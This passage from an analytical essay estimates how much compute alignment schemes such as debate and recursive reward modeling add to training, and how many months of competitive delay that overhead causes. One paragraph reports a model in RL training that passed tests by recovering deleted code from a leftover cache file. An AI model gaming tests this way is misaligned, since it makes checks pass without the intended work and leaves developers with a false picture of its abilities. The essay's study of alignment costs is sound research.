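The formula is for a scheme applied to all of post-training, but a developer might use the scheme only where ordinary rewards are unreliable. In training *DeepSeek-V3.2*, simple rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, while a reward model that writes out its judgments scored general tasks. Suppose a developer with a similar setup used debate only for the general tasks, and these took a fifth of post-training compute before debate was added. With s at 50 percent and m at 5, the total multiplier would be 1.4 instead of 3.

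Restricting a scheme in this way could leave out tasks that need it. Composer 2.5 trained on programming tasks where it had to reimplement a feature removed from a codebase, and tests decided whether it had succeeded. According to Cursor, in one task the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Tests can show that the code works but not that the model wrote it honestly.

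Before the final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. A developer using this method could save compute by applying an alignment scheme only to the final round, but the model would already have learned from specialists trained without the scheme.

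Developers also post-train the same base model more than once. Composer 1 and 1.5 shared a base, as did Composer 2 and 2.5. If post-training each version takes a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base, s is 17 percent for one version. Over five versions, post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, and s reaches 50 percent. The invented scheme's total multiplier would be 1.67 for the first version and 3 for the whole series.

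All these shares are shares of FLOP, and post-training usually takes a larger share of chip time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of the chips' peak speed and that reinforcement learning achieves much less. If reinforcement learning runs at half the utilization of pretraining, a 20 percent share of FLOP becomes a third of the chip time. The total multiplier for the invented scheme then rises from 1.8 to 2.33 when measured in chip-hours, which determine the bill.

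### The best split between stages

Companies may change the shares they have chosen so far. Researchers have begun to study which split gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Wilhelm and Kao studied the separate question of how to divide compute within reinforcement learning, which affects m more than s.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because it made it practical to train many small models from scratch. Each model first learned to predict moves in human games and then learned from examples of reasoning about puzzles. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For four sizes between 20 million and 680 million, they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints at different stages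 of pretraining. This let them look for the best point to switch to reinforcement learning under each total budget.

With small training budgets, it was best to use nearly everything for pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieved little when it started from a weak model. As budgets grew, further pretraining helped less, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million parameters.

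Shen and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs:

performance = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀).

Here C is the compute for reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term depends on how well the model predicts moves after pretraining. The gain from each tenfold increase in C is g, which is larger for models that have seen more pretraining data. According to the formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. For the invented scheme, that would raise the total multiplier from 1.8 to 2.1.

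The budgets in this calculation stop at 10²¹ FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute for pretraining a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The result also depends on how success is measured. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the models' first attempts, but more pretraining was often the better use of compute when any success in 16 attempts counted. The researchers did train one language model, with 1 billion parameters, on mathematics. That experiment confirmed that pretraining predicts later gains from reinforcement learning, but it did not test the best split of compute between the two.

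The result is different for large budgets in a theoretical model. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reduced each stage to a single-layer network to calculate how it learns. The stages are pretraining, supervised training on labels that are sometimes wrong, and reinforcement learning that gives a reward only when every decision in a sequence is right. Pretraining always receives the largest share of the budget. As the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls.

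Sparse rewards explain much of the trade-off between the two later stages, supervised training and reinforcement learning. If a model must get six decisions right to receive a reward, one that gets each decision right half the time is rewarded in one of 64 attempts on average, while one that is right 90 percent of the time is rewarded in more than half. Supervised training gets the model past the early period of rare rewards, and longer supervised training also improves the final result. Noisier labels make supervised training less useful and shift the best split towards reinforcement learning.

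If the share of training spent on reinforcement learning eventually falls, the overhead of debate or recursive reward modeling would fall with it. Amplification might not benefit, because it can supply targets for supervised training and would then multiply the cost of that stage instead. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly simplified. It holds fixed what the network learned in pretraining and ignores the cost of obtaining labels, which would matter a lot for amplification. The only finding they checked on a real language model was that supervised training shortens the slow start of reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that the share must keep rising, but it gives little basis for estimating where it might start to fall.

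Mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, may also reduce the share of training to which alignment schemes' multipliers apply. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems. Some of the models continued ordinary prediction training on harder problems before reinforcement learning. For the same compute, they did 10.8 percent better on the hardest problems than models given reinforcement learning alone. If a developer moves compute from reinforcement learning to mid-training, most alignment schemes' multipliers no longer apply to it.

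There are also practical limits on how far reinforcement learning's share of training compute can rise. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning could grow so fast only because it started from a very low base. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* calculates from OpenAI's published results that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a finished model use 100 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected growth in reinforcement learning to slow to the pace of total training compute, about fourfold a year, once it reached a similar scale. On either account the share would level off, though possibly at 50 percent or more.

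### Changing the split to reduce the overhead

A developer who adopts a more compute-intensive scheme can change how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training. If the same post-training now takes five times as much compute, using more pretraining and fewer rollouts may reach the same performance with less total compute than keeping the old split.

A simple model shows how much this could save. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of performance, which may differ between the two stages, and the baseline already uses the best split. The best split then stays the same after post-training becomes m times as expensive. If the total budget grows by a factor of K, pretraining also grows by K, while the number of rollouts changes by K/m. Performance is unchanged when

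K^(1 − s) × (K/m)^s = 1, which gives K = m^s.

With m at 5, the total multiplier falls from 1.8 to 1.38 when s is 20 percent, from 3 to 2.24 when s is 50 percent, and from 4.4 to 3.9 when s is 85 percent. The proportional saving is smallest at 85 percent, where the overhead is largest.

The calculation measures performance but not alignment. In the 50 percent example, the developer does 2.24 times as much pretraining but generates fewer than half as many rollouts. The scheme has its effect through those rollouts, so cutting them could remove part of its benefit. None of these studies measured how much alignment training a model needs, separately from how much training it needs to be capable.

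### Final runs and the rest of research

The costs so far apply to the training run that produces a finished model. Companies use far more compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release than on that final run. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total research and development (R&D) spending on compute at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they used documents from stock market listings in January 2026. Their OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of its 2024 spending.

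The last column of the table gives the multiplier for total R&D compute spending if a company applies the invented scheme only to its final runs. It assumes that half of the spending on each final run goes to post-training, so the multiplier for the run itself is 3.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.19 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 1.25 |
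| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 1.45 |

If final runs take a fraction f of R&D spending, the formula is

1 + f × s × (m − 1).

A company that also used the scheme in every experiment, with the same split between stages, would face the full multiplier of 3. OpenAI's $5 billion budget would then rise to $15 billion, compared with about $6 billion if the scheme were used only in final runs. The assumed 50 percent is probably too high for 2024. For its spending estimate, Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training their base models. Even at 30 percent, applying the scheme only to final runs would have raised R&D spending by about 9 percent.

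The true figure for most developers would lie between the two extremes. Pretraining experiments and most synthetic data generation don't need the scheme. But a developer has to tune post-training with the scheme in place, because the scheme may change which settings work best. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, for example, the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. If the scheme covered OpenAI's final runs and a fifth of its other R&D spending, the multiplier would be 1.55.

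The move towards post-training may increase experimentation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Scaling up post-training takes many tests, and OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An alignment scheme with many settings to tune would add to those tests.

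The R&D shares are uncertain. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most final runs from FLOP counts, assumed utilization and rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that family of models, the share falls to 12.2 percent. The shares are also of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

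The company that first develops a scheme would bear much of its experimental cost. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can skip some experiments by learning from published work and rumours, although the three companies they examine give no clear evidence either way. If a leading developer published a working scheme and its settings, a follower might pay for little more than the overhead on its final runs, while the leader would also have paid for the failed versions.

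## Turning extra compute into months of delay

A developer whose alignment scheme multiplies total training compute by m can wait until it has m times as much. If the compute available for training grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches m times its starting level after

log(m) / log(g) years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a scheme that doubles the compute needed to train a model delays it by 5.2 months, and one that needs ten times as much delays it by 17 months. A scheme that multiplies only post-training compute by 5 delays the model by about two and a half weeks if post-training is originally 2 percent of the total, and by 8 months if it is half.

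While growth stays steady, a fixed multiplier delays every model by the same number of months. If the multiplier doubles with each level of recursion, each level adds 5.2 months of delay, and twenty levels add 8.6 years. If each level instead adds half the baseline compute, twenty levels give a multiplier of 11 and a delay of about 18 months.

### Growth in compute and efficiency

Better algorithms and training data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, g rises from 5 to 15. The table shows the delay in months for several rates of improvement, with compute growing fivefold a year in every case.

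| Multiplier | No efficiency gain (g = 5) | 3 times a year (g = 15) | 10 times a year (g = 50) | 60 times a year (g = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 4.8 |

Little of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate of compute. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for that rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, so doubling the compute requirement adds a delay of 4.6 to 6 months, before accounting for any efficiency gain.

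Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three between 3 and 4 times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The evidence is poor because companies rarely publish their training compute and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

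The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell after a model first reached that score. Averaging the same data another way gave 16. These rates apply better to a developer catching up with a rival than to a leader trying to reach a new level of capability, so the last column is not a reliable guide for a leader.

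Multiplying the two growth rates may also count some progress twice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as compute increases. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

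If all efficiency gains came from scale in this way, the delays would be those in the first column. Suppose that compute C is worth C^(1 + b), where b measures how quickly efficiency improves with scale. A multiplier of m then divides the value of a developer's compute by m^(1 + b), while a year of growth multiplies it by 5^(1 + b). The exponent cancels, so a multiplier of 2 causes a delay of 5.2 months whatever b is. But the experiments behind this argument used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³.

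Measuring capability directly avoids multiplying the two rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained with a single recipe, and found that capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Halving the compute lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the field makes up that loss in 2.5 months. A tenfold reduction lowers capability by 0.39 units, which takes 8.4 months to make up.

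Doubling the compute required causes an estimated delay of 1.8 to 3 months, depending on which Llama family the estimate is based on. The delay would be longer if capability has become more sensitive to compute since those models, as the argument about scale implies. A doubling probably delays a leader by two to five months, and a tenfold increase by seven to 17 months.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months.

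The lag may be longer than four months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, which the best models would take about seven months to gain at the recent pace of 14 points a year. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* argues, based on a comparison with private tests, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside providers running faulty versions of the open models.

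Leads among the top closed developers are shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

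Rearranging the formula gives the multiplier that would use up a whole lead of L months, which is g^(L/12).

| Lead | g = 5 | g = 15 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median stay at the top) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 months (o1) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 months (closed over open-weight models) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 7 months (the same gap in cybersecurity) | 2.6 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 12 months (GPT-4) | 5 | 15 | 50 |

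A developer that wants to keep half its lead is limited to the square root of these multipliers. With a four-month lead and g at 15, that is about 1.6 instead of 2.5. The seven-week figure also depends partly on when companies release their models, so it is a rough guide to how far apart the companies are in development.

Comparing developers' compute avoids the uncertainty about growth. If a leader has twice as much compute as its rival and both grow at the same rate, a doubling cancels the advantage whether g is 5 or 50. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip:

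- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.62 million

If a training scheme doubled all of OpenAI's compute needs, the company's 1.74 million chips would do the work of 0.87 million, fewer than any of the others had except SpaceXAI. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind may have had more chips than OpenAI. The estimates also include chips that serve customers, which a training scheme would not affect.

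### Spending more instead of waiting

Developers can often get the extra compute a training method needs sooner by moving it from other work than by waiting for their supply to grow. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending, so doubling the compute for those runs within the same budget would mean cutting everything else by about 11 percent. If OpenAI's R&D compute grew fourfold a year, as its total compute did in 2024 and 2025, growth would replace the amount taken from other work in 24 days. At the same growth rate, the compute available to each final run would take six months to double.

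A tenfold multiplier would take 96 percent of the original R&D budget, leaving almost nothing for experiments. If the budget grew fourfold a year, OpenAI would need 5.4 months before it could cover the larger runs without cutting other research. Both calculations assume that the experiments do not use the scheme. Even a small cut to experiments could slow later progress, since developers use them to find more efficient methods.

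Waiting for compute to double also means spending more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so spending on a training run rises by about 70 percent in the 5.2 months that compute takes to double. Chip performance per dollar grows much more slowly than compute, by 49 percent a year, so a developer with a fixed budget and no gain in efficiency would have to wait 1.7 years for twice the compute.

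A developer can also train for longer on the same chips. Doubling a 100-day run adds 3.3 months, less than the 5.2 months of waiting at g = 5, but a tenfold increase would stretch the run to almost three years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because a developer that starts later can use better hardware and methods. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and may reach that limit around 2027, which would leave little room to extend them further.

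A developer can get more compute only if someone has chips to sell or rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was already in use, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. A developer that cannot find such a deal may have to wait for a new data centre to be built, which takes about two years for a gigawatt site.

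Growth in training compute could also slow once the leading developers use most of the world's chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. If growth in training compute fell to threefold a year, doubling the compute a training run needs would delay it by 7.6 months without efficiency gains. This would not necessarily make a scheme less practical, because rivals would slow down too and a given advantage in compute would last longer.

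### How much capability the compute buys

A developer could also accept a slightly weaker model and release it on time. Halving compute lowers the score by 0.12 units on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, about a ninth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A tenfold reduction lowers it by more than a third of that difference. Since the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, even the smaller loss could move a developer from first place to the middle of the group.

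Compute matters less to followers, because they can learn from the leader. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. With g at 15, the formula gives a delay of almost 11 months for that difference in compute.

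Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could narrow the gap several-fold by training on the leaders' outputs, but probably not close it. They can also copy published ideas and hire researchers from the leaders. If training on outputs let a follower manage with a third of the compute, a leader's tenfold advantage would shrink to 3.3-fold, and a scheme with a multiplier of 3.3 would use up the rest. Leaders could protect more of their advantage by keeping their strongest models private, but they would lose the revenue from selling access.

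The alignment scheme may itself make the model more capable. If it triples training compute but improves the model as much as doubling compute would, the net multiplier is 1.5, and the delay at g = 15 falls from 4.9 months to 1.8. If it improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, the developer gains 2.3 months.

Changes to post-training can have effects this large. *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that include a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some mathematics and science benchmarks. The evidence for alignment schemes is less encouraging, since debate raised accuracy only slightly in Google DeepMind's experiment and prover-verifier training lowered it. If a scheme did greatly improve capability, rivals would have a reason to adopt it too. The extra compute would then become part of ordinary training, and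 the first developer would lose its advantage.

### Whether a doubling is affordable

A good argument for preferring a fixed compute multiplier to one that grows with recursion depth is that the fixed multiplier causes the same number of months of delay however hard the tasks become. Some conclude that any leader can absorb this delay, but that assumes the leader is far enough ahead and willing to give up some of its lead. GPT-4's one-year lead would have been long enough for compute growth alone to offset a fivefold multiplier, but no model has led for that long since.

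The opposite view is that even doubling compute would cause too much delay in a close race. At the growth rates in the table, a developer with a seven-week lead could use a multiplier of at most 1.7 without falling behind, so a doubling would put it behind. This view assumes that developers act separately and that falling behind for a few weeks matters a great deal. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks suggests that a leading developer will sometimes accept losing a few weeks. Six weeks corresponds to a multiplier between 1.2 and 1.6.

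The two views differ little for very small or very large multipliers. Under either view, an overhead of 10 percent adds a delay of three weeks or less, and a tenfold multiplier would use up even a seven-month lead. The views differ most for multipliers between roughly 1.5 and 5, where many of the estimates for debate and recursive reward modeling fall.

Coordination could let developers accept multipliers in this middle range without losing their lead. Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness allows the lead to belong to a group of teams. If all the leading closed developers adopted the same scheme, none would fall behind the others, and the lead that matters would be the group's lead over everyone else. With a four-month lead over open-weight developers and g at 15, the group could stay ahead using a scheme that doubled training compute, but not one that tripled it. With a seven-month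 lead, it could stay ahead with a multiplier of almost 5.

Such a group would have to include every developer close to the frontier, or outsiders would have to be unable to catch up. Faster efficiency gains reduce the delay from a given multiplier but make it harder to keep outsiders behind. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored ones. Doubling the compute might then delay the group by only a month or two, but many more developers would have to accept that delay.
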